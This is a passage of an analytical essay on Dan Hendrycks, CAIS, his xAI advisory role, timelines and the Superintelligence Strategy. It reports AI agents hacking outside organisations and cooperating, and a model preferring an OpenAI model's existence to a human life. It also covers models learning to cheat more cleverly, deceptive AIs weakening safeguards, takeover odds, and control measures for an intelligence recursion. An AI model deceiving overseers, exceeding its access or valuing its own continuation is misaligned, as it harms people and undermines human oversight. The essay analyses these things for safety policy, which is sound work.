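The best written evidence of his influence is xAI's risk management framework, which the company published as a draft in February 2025 and in a fuller version that August. The framework sets out how xAI will test its models for dangerous abilities and what results it will accept before release. Several of the tests, including WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test for hazardous knowledge and MASK for lying, come from CAIS and its partners.

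Hendrycks's advice may explain the choice of tests, but an earlier commitment is enough to explain why the framework exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other leading developers promised governments that they would publish such documents. Developers that Hendrycks does not advise also use CAIS benchmarks.

xAI set a lenient limit for dishonesty. It committed to releasing only models that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a limit Grok 2 would have exceeded. Such a limit can still be useful if the company lowers it over time, as Hendrycks said he wanted. Otherwise, meeting it mostly shows that the newest model is somewhat better than an old one.

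The framework also came after the release of Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025 without a public safety report. Hendrycks said on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish its results until August. Boaz Barak, the Harvard computer scientist who had endorsed Hendrycks's textbook, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Barak was working at OpenAI, a competitor, but his complaint was easy to check because xAI had not published its results. For a month, outsiders had to rely partly on the word of Hendrycks, who was advising the company.

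That July, Grok produced antisemitic posts. Hendrycks said in October that xAI had responded by adding more checks and longer delays before releasing updates, which he called "a very positive development". If so, this is the kind of change that safety advocates want, since xAI accepted slower releases in a competitive market. However, the claim comes from Hendrycks, and he did not describe the checks in detail or say whether he had proposed them. The public outcry alone could have led xAI to act.

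A later failure casts some doubt on how much had changed. In early 2026 xAI let users create fake nude photographs of real people for weeks, and stopped only under pressure from the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Checks on updates might not have prevented this, because xAI may have chosen to allow it rather than overlooked a fault. But a safety adviser should be able to influence a decision to allow harmful use.

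Hendrycks's contacts at xAI also changed. Babuschkin left in August 2025 and started a fund for AI safety, and by February 2026 six of the company's twelve founders had gone. Influence that depends on personal relationships can disappear when the people involved leave, unless they have already turned the advice into rules that bind their successors.

Supporters of the advisory role can also argue that it may have helped win Musk's backing for SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit. He was well placed to persuade Musk, but Musk had warned about AI for years before they met. Hendrycks gave the credit to Musk, who he said "takes this much more seriously" than the heads of other AI companies.

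### Schmidt's and Wang's interests

Schmidt's philanthropy supported Hendrycks well before they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In 2023, Schmidt Sciences gave him a fellowship for representation engineering, a method for controlling AI models by finding patterns in their internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty or harm. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken those patterns, or use them to trigger circuit breakers. The fellowship connected Hendrycks with Schmidt's network but gave him no obvious reason to write about deterrence.

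Schmidt also had business interests in the subject. He was an early investor in Anthropic and had started a company that makes military drones. He had been the first chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, and had long urged the Pentagon to buy autonomous drone swarms instead of relying on tanks and fighter jets. The strategy recommends that the United States secure its supply of drones. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation, for its article *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, that it would be "extremely bad news" if the country had not made substantial progress on this within two years.

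Wang's company was a defence contractor. The week the strategy came out, the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a Scale-led project that uses AI agents for military planning. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that armed forces will need AI in their command systems, a market Scale was already entering. Wang's later job at Meta gave him a more direct interest in the race to superintelligence, but he took it three months after publication, so it could have influenced the text only if he was already planning the move.

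These interests could have affected which proposals went into the strategy or how prominent they were, but they explain its central concern less well. Hendrycks and his co-authors were writing about military competition in 2021. In 2023, more than a year before he became Scale's adviser, he told Time that the companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction" because the most dangerous race would be between armed forces.

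Several of the proposals would also be bad for AI companies. The strategy calls for compulsory government tests, a presumption that developers are partly responsible for catastrophic misuse, and large data centres that remain open to foreign sabotage. A company seeking favourable policy would be unlikely to ask for any of these. The drone and command proposals deserve more suspicion because they match what two of the three authors were selling or promoting. Readers can compare them with independent advice, such as studies of how drones have changed the war in Ukraine.

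### Influence and independence

The argument for advising a developer depends on what would happen otherwise. If xAI would build the same models at the same speed without Hendrycks, even a small improvement in its testing is a gain. He also learns how a leading developer works, which could make his policy proposals more practical. An outsider may not know whether a test would delay a release by a day or by months.

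The argument is weaker if his presence helps xAI grow. A well-known safety researcher may reassure recruits, investors and officials, which can benefit xAI even if it ignores his advice. His low pay does not prevent this, and an adviser who takes almost no money may lend the company more credibility because he looks more independent.

Access can also make criticism harder. Hendrycks described Musk in 2025 as "a very enjoyable person to work with" and praised his independence from investors. He added that no other AI company had officially supported SB 1047. This was true only on a strict definition of support, since Amodei had given the bill qualified backing. Hendrycks may have been sincere, but an adviser who criticised the company he advised as freely as other companies might soon lose his access.

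The Center for AI Safety has described how ties to Anthropic can soften safety researchers' criticism of the company. Hendrycks's ties to xAI could have the same effect. He has much less money at stake with xAI, but he could lose access to the company.

Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends on how much Hendrycks has changed xAI, and most of the evidence comes from him or from people who admire him. xAI could settle part of the question by publishing which releases it delayed, for how long and on whose advice.

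### How CAIS treats xAI and its competitors

CAIS's newsletter has covered OpenAI and Anthropic more prominently than xAI. CAIS's *Archive* lists twelve issues from June to November 2026. OpenAI appears in the headlines or subheadings of five, Anthropic in four, and SpaceXAI in one, for releasing a model.

This is weak evidence of favouritism, because OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for more of the news. Agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated with one another before the attack on Hugging Face. Any newsletter on AI safety would have covered this, whoever its authors advised. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* treated Musk much like his rivals, grouping him with Amodei and Altman as executives who wanted a slowdown.

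Hendrycks's own essays are more selective about which companies they name. In September 2026 he published *Suicidal Compassion*, an attack on utilitarians at AI companies. Utilitarians believe that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Hendrycks warned that some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The article's keywords include Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but not xAI, which may just reflect where he thinks such people work.

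The clearest difference is the MisAnthropic Statement, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that Babuschkin signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. The statement also accuses Anthropic's rivals of racing to build superintelligence through self-improving AI, but names only Anthropic.

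Much of that charge would apply to xAI. The Decoder reported that when co-founder Jimmy Ba left in February 2026, he predicted that self-improving AI could "likely go live" within twelve months. xAI had also released Grok 4 before publishing the model's safety results, and its image tools had caused a scandal.

CAIS has a reason to single out Anthropic, since no other developer has done so much to present itself as responsible. In the press release, Hendrycks argued that a company cannot convincingly claim to be safe while weakening its earlier commitments. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's reputation, but it does not establish that Anthropic is more dangerous than xAI, a conclusion investors could easily have drawn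 from the statement. CAIS's case would have been stronger if it had applied the same criteria to every leading developer, especially one that its director had advised.

CAIS's research has been more even-handed. Hendrycks was already advising xAI when CAIS and Scale published the MASK results, which ranked xAI's Grok 2 last for honesty and an Anthropic model first.

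## What the turn implies about timelines and technical tractability

Hendrycks's ties to companies do little to explain why he wanted governments to treat superintelligence as a security threat. His beliefs may explain more. CAIS may have moved from training students to advising governments because it came to expect dangerous AI sooner, or because it lost confidence in technical research. Hendrycks and his colleagues have spoken about both subjects, and their statements are better evidence than guesses based on what CAIS did.

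### Hendrycks's timelines

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika described the future they were preparing for as far away. By July 2023 Hendrycks had helped test ChatGPT for dangerous behaviour, and he gave Scharfenberg much shorter forecasts of one year for hacking and bioweapons and two years for AI that could not be pulled back.

In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier that AGI could arrive "in the next few years". He expected uneven progress and said it would not surprise him if AI did most of the work on mathematics papers before he had a robot at home that could fold his laundry. Later that year AI Frontiers, the magazine he edits, introduced an article on the AGI score with the claim that AI was already halfway to AGI and that mostly ordinary research and engineering would cover the rest. But the remaining problems may be harder, so a score of half the points doesn't necessarily mean that half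 the time or effort is behind us.

Hendrycks called the dangers he described in 2023 plausible rather than likely, so events could not strictly prove him wrong, but his one-year estimate was too early as a rough forecast. OpenAI's o3 model outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test 21 months after the interview, and answering questions about viruses is still much easier than making a weapon. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the clearest public cases of AI models hacking companies on their own, which came in 2026. The forecast looks more accurate under a less demanding definition of hacking.

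His two-year warning has fared worse. According to the Center for AI Safety, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and had lifted the restrictions by early July. So a year after Hendrycks's two-year period had ended, officials could still limit access to a leading model. The remark about laundry has held up well. Rob Wiblin says in his introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that AI has already automated mathematics. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expected robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by the following year.

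Other researchers also had short timelines by then. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if nobody slowed down, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

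Hendrycks's timelines, accurate or not, seem to have shortened between 2022 and mid-2023, about when CAIS began its public warnings. They did not obviously shorten again before *Superintelligence Strategy*. If anything, "the next few years" in 2025 was less urgent than "within two years" in 2023. Shorter timelines could therefore help explain why CAIS started to address the public, but they are a poor explanation for its later move to national security.

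### Tame and wicked problems

The most direct statement on technical research is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished tame problems from wicked ones, an idea they took from a 1973 article on planning by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber. A tame problem has clear boundaries and a test for success, so researchers can experiment until they solve it. A wicked problem is open-ended and has ambiguous requirements, and each attempt to solve it can create new difficulties, so people have to keep managing it.

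Most areas of AI risk contain both kinds, as these examples from the strategy show.

| Area | Tame problem | Wicked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Train AI to refuse harmful requests | Coordinate countries; give companies reasons to prevent misuse |
| Deterrence | Prepare cyberattacks on data centres | Agree on thresholds; signal intentions; watch rival projects |
| Compute security | Add location checks to chips | Enforce export controls; verify disposal of old chips |
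| Information security | Repair known flaws in developers' computers | Stop disloyal staff; balance security with productivity |
| Loss of control | Make current AIs follow instructions | Steer a fast-changing population of AIs; find unknown dangers |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that managing AI risk "is not primarily a technical challenge". That sounds like a break with the 2021 research agenda, most of which addresses tame problems. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika had judged problems more tractable if they had benchmarks, but problems whose requirements keep changing are hard to benchmark. On this view, the plan to attract academics with measurable problems could address only part of the danger.

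Hendrycks never expected one technical discovery to make AI safe, and the 2021 agenda already relied on several imperfect layers of defence. The later strategy gave institutions more of the work and renamed the remaining problems.

The table's last row also leaves out an important kind of research. Many alignment researchers are trying to develop methods that would still work on much more capable systems. This work is broader than making current AIs follow instructions but narrower than steering a whole population of evolving AIs. If it succeeded, part of the wicked problem would become tame. The strategy gives reasons to doubt that this will happen soon, but the classification alone does not rule it out.

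### Controlling one AI and controlling many

Hendrycks and colleagues were fairly optimistic about individual systems. They wrote that today's AIs "can be reasonably controlled" if developers apply the available methods carefully throughout a model's development. One method, output control, rewards good behaviour and penalises bad, but its effects may be superficial, just as a psychopath can learn to lie better to a parole officer. The other, representation control, changes a model's internal activity directly. They thought the two methods worked better together, though still imperfectly.

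Hendrycks and colleagues suggested using these methods to replace a model's undesirable values, which it can acquire in training without anyone programming them. They reported, for example, that GPT-4o preferred the existence of an OpenAI model to the life of a middle-class American. They proposed that an assembly of ordinary citizens debate and vote, and that developers train AIs to share the preferences the citizens express. This assumes that developers can change a model's values reliably enough for the votes to matter.

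They were much less optimistic about an intelligence recursion. If people started one at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They gave three reasons:

- To control a recursion, developers must first control the AIs that begin it, and current safeguards are only moderately reliable.
- Researchers cannot repeatedly test the later stages on a large scale, because a failed test could be a catastrophe.
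- The AIs keep changing, so a safeguard that works on one generation may fail on the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the task to keeping a large institution from drifting from its mission. Well-meaning people can together cause harm that none of them intended, and a population of individually well-behaved AIs might do the same. The people in charge therefore have to watch the whole population as well as each AI.

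The strategy nevertheless describes safeguards that a recursion project could use. Developers could give the AIs only short-term tasks and limit their hacking skills, which would make it harder for them to copy themselves to other computers. Developers could also cut the data centre off from the internet and tell the AIs little about their situation. Lie detectors could look for signs of deception in the AIs' internal activity, and AIs could check each other's code. Human reviewers would provide a final check.

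These safeguards slow the project down. If people review every important decision, the work can go only as fast as they do, and testing uses chips that could otherwise speed up research. A country in a race will be tempted to cut back on both. People could not keep up with so many changes, so the AIs would have to help improve the safeguards, but a deceptive AI might weaken them instead.

The qualifier "full-throttle" matters because Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that states might one day supervise a slow recursion together. They thought technical safeguards could make such a recursion safer, but doubted that competing states would go slowly enough. That is why their summary of threats and responses lists deterrence, instead of research, as the response to losing control of a recursion. The threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent states from attempting a fast one.

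Events in 2026 gave the distinction some support. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, so testing each alone might have missed part of the danger. But they were not designing their successors, and the attack also casts doubt on how well developers could control their existing systems. Christiano observed that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. This is close to the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues had described in output control.

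### The critique of mechanistic interpretability

Two months after the strategy came out, Hendrycks attacked mechanistic interpretability, one of the best-known kinds of technical safety research. It tries to identify the neurons and circuits that produce a model's behaviour. Amodei had just written an essay in favour of it. He thought it could help where the law requires decisions to be explainable, and could show scientists why a model makes a correct prediction about DNA or proteins. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

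Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that modern AI is too complex for this approach, just as the weather is too complex for meteorologists to predict by tracking every air molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can comfortably think about perhaps a paragraph of explanation, which is less than a kilobyte and so at least a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured everything the model did, engineers could probably build a much smaller model to do the same job. An incomplete explanation will tend to omit the rare cases in which many accidents happen.

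They also criticised the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded most strongly to other kinds when they used different data.

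Google DeepMind spent months studying how its model Chinchilla did a single task. The researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved, but those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later tried sparse autoencoders, which are meant to describe a model's internal activity using a few features, but these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent" and recommended spending less on it.

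Their argument about size is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model is lying needs a much smaller explanation. The DeepMind example is also narrower than the newsletter version of the article suggests. That version says DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, but the version on the AI Frontiers website says this only of DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders.

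Hendrycks and Hiscott still supported technical research, but they preferred representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits. They pointed out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the overall pattern matters more than any one part. Hendrycks and his collaborators had already used the method to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought researchers could make significant progress on safety without a mechanistic understanding of AI, and called this a "cause for optimism".

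Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he had a professional stake in the comparison. He also wrote that he had been pointing out the limits of interpretability for years. The article is therefore good evidence of which technical research he favours, but it only weakly suggests that he had recently lost faith in technical research as a whole.

### When slow work pays off too late

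Short timelines would give CAIS a reason to change its work even if technical research were promising. A student who takes a course in AI safety may need years to produce useful results, and dangerous AI could arrive first.

A simple calculation, which does not come from CAIS, shows how much this matters. Suppose a project takes L years to pay off, the median arrival of dangerous AI is M years away, and the chance of arrival is the same in every year that it has not yet happened. The chance that the project pays off in time is then

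2^(−L/M).

If L equals M, the chance is one half. The table compares a project that takes one year with another that takes five.

| Median arrival (M) | One-year project | Five-year project | Second chance divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 10 years | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 3 years | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1.7 years | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

With a median of 20 years, the five-year project is the better choice if, when it pays off in time, it would do at least 15% more good than the one-year project. With a median of three years, it has to do about two and a half times as much good. The last row uses the median implied by Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year, which raises the requirement to about five times as much.

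A large change in timelines can be a good reason to drop slow work. But it is harder to infer short timelines from a decision to drop slow work, partly because CAIS's policy work has not been especially fast. The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, more than eighteen months after its introduction. California took about as long to get from SB 1047 to the weaker SB 53. An agreement between the United States and China on inspecting AI projects could take much longer.

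Some technical work produces useful results sooner. Hendrycks received his fellowship for representation engineering in 2023, and by early 2025 developers could use circuit breakers, which grew out of that research, against requests for help with weapons. Textbooks and courses probably take the longest of CAIS's activities to produce results, yet CAIS published its textbook more than a year after Hendrycks gave his shortest timelines, and it announced a new introductory course in October 2026.

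Policy work can also give researchers more time. If a law or an agreement moved the median arrival from three years away to five, the chance that a five-year research project would produce results in time would rise from 31% to 50%. Someone could therefore move into policy because they thought technical research was promising but needed more time. In 2026, Amodei made a similar argument for slowing down.

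The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk is constant. People who expect AI to speed up its own development usually think the risk will rise. If it does, then for a given median, a one-year project is safer than the table suggests, and a project that finishes well after the median is riskier. The formula treats arrival as a single moment after which the work is useless, though some methods might help people control AI that already exists.

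### Other reasons to move into policy

If other motives could have led CAIS to do the same things, its conduct is weaker evidence about its leaders' timelines. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer first considers short and long timelines equally likely, and gives CAIS an 80% chance of moving into policy if its leaders had short timelines and a 60% chance if they had long ones. Learning that CAIS made the move raises the observer's probability of short timelines only from 50% to 57%. Whatever the exact numbers, the move is weak evidence if CAIS would probably have made it under long timelines too.

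Politicians had become more willing to listen, which is a reason for the turn that does not depend on timelines. The reasons Hendrycks gave Frazier for publishing the strategy in March 2025 included the rapid improvement of AI, which does concern timelines, but also the closer race with China and the proposal for an American Manhattan Project, which need not. A strategist who expected superintelligence in 2045 might still have thought this was a good time to argue against a race.

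Comparative advantage could also have favored the turn. Many universities can teach a course, but few people could have persuaded the heads of rival AI companies to sign a one-sentence statement, or written a strategy with a former chief executive of Google. Even if technical research were more valuable overall, Hendrycks might reasonably have left more of it to others.

The field of AI safety had also grown. In 2022 many AI companies had no safety team, so CAIS could add a lot by bringing in researchers. In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott complained about how much talent and money companies and institutes had put into interpretability alone. In a larger field, one more fellowship or competition probably makes less difference. This is a reason for CAIS to do less field-building, but not necessarily a reason to work on deterrence.

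Donors may also have influenced the turn, since CAIS had to replace its main funder after 2023 and some of the new donors may have preferred policy. No public evidence shows that any of them asked for the change. Hendrycks's interest in rivalry between states goes back to 2021, before donors could have suggested it.

That long-standing interest best explains the content of CAIS's policy work. Hendrycks told Frazier that he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily and wanted states to compete over robots, chips and drones instead of superintelligence. If competition is the root of the problem, better safety methods are not enough, because a company or a government may refuse to use anything that slows it down.

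Hendrycks's view of ordinary chatbots fits this explanation. He said adding safeguards against biological misuse was "pretty easy" and tests for malicious use took about a week. On this view, companies already had workable methods and needed only a strong enough reason to use them, which the law could provide. He was advising xAI at the time and cited its safety framework, so he had some reason to make the task sound easy. He expected AI agents to be harder, because developers might have to watch them more closely to avoid lawsuits.

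Hendrycks had held this belief since 2021, so it cannot by itself explain why CAIS moved when it did. Governments' growing interest explains the timing better, and shorter timelines may have added urgency in 2023. A person could also hold this belief without becoming more pessimistic about technical research.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* shows how little a public act can reveal about the beliefs behind it. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster, both signed the statement. Their signatures alone did not reveal either man's timelines or his confidence in alignment research.

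In a press release, CAIS called Anthropic's work on recursively self-improving AI a "reckless attempt". That is consistent with the strategy's claim that people would probably lose control of a fast recursion. It also suggests that by late 2026 CAIS thought companies were already trying to start one.

### Technical work since 2025

CAIS does not appear to have given up on technical research. Most of its prominent publications since *Superintelligence Strategy* have been technical, from the MASK honesty test to CheatBench, and only the paper on deterrence by betrayal is mainly about security policy.

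A short list of prominent projects does not establish what share of CAIS's output is technical, because those projects may not be typical. CAIS has not published a breakdown of its papers or staff time by type of work. Its newsletter is no substitute, because it covers the news as well as CAIS's own research. Three of the twelve issues from June to November 2026 mentioned benchmarks or technical reports in their headlines or subheadings, but that reflects what CAIS thought its readers would want to know more than what its researchers were doing.

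CAIS's technical work seems to have changed more clearly in kind than in amount. Some of its best-known earlier projects offered methods for making models safer, such as unlearning and circuit breakers. Most of the prominent projects since March 2025 measure what models can do or how they behave. Measurement is useful to officials and can produce results quickly. It can also help technical researchers, since a developer needs a test for cheating to tell whether it has reduced cheating. The change fits a shift towards policymakers, but it could equally come from Hendrycks's old belief that a field needs good measurements to make progress.

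### Two other choices

Christiano has very short timelines and still leads a technical organisation, the Alignment Research Center. It works on a theoretical approach to alignment that could serve as a backup if today's methods fail completely. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. One hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion, and earlier theoretical work might help them. Slow research can therefore be worthwhile to someone with short timelines if it has a small chance of being decisive.

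Outside his technical research, Christiano has advised the US government, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and argued publicly that developers should probably slow down now. He estimates that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about even. He and Hendrycks agree on much of the danger, but their organisations divide their effort differently.

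MIRI went further than CAIS in moving away from technical work. It had spent most of its history on alignment theory, but in early 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication. One reason it gave was that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

CAIS has not given that reason for its own turn. Hendrycks and colleagues called a recursion project "currently ill-advised", but they described safeguards for one and hoped states would eventually supervise a slow recursion together. MIRI's proposed limit on training would forbid such a project until researchers could show it was safe.
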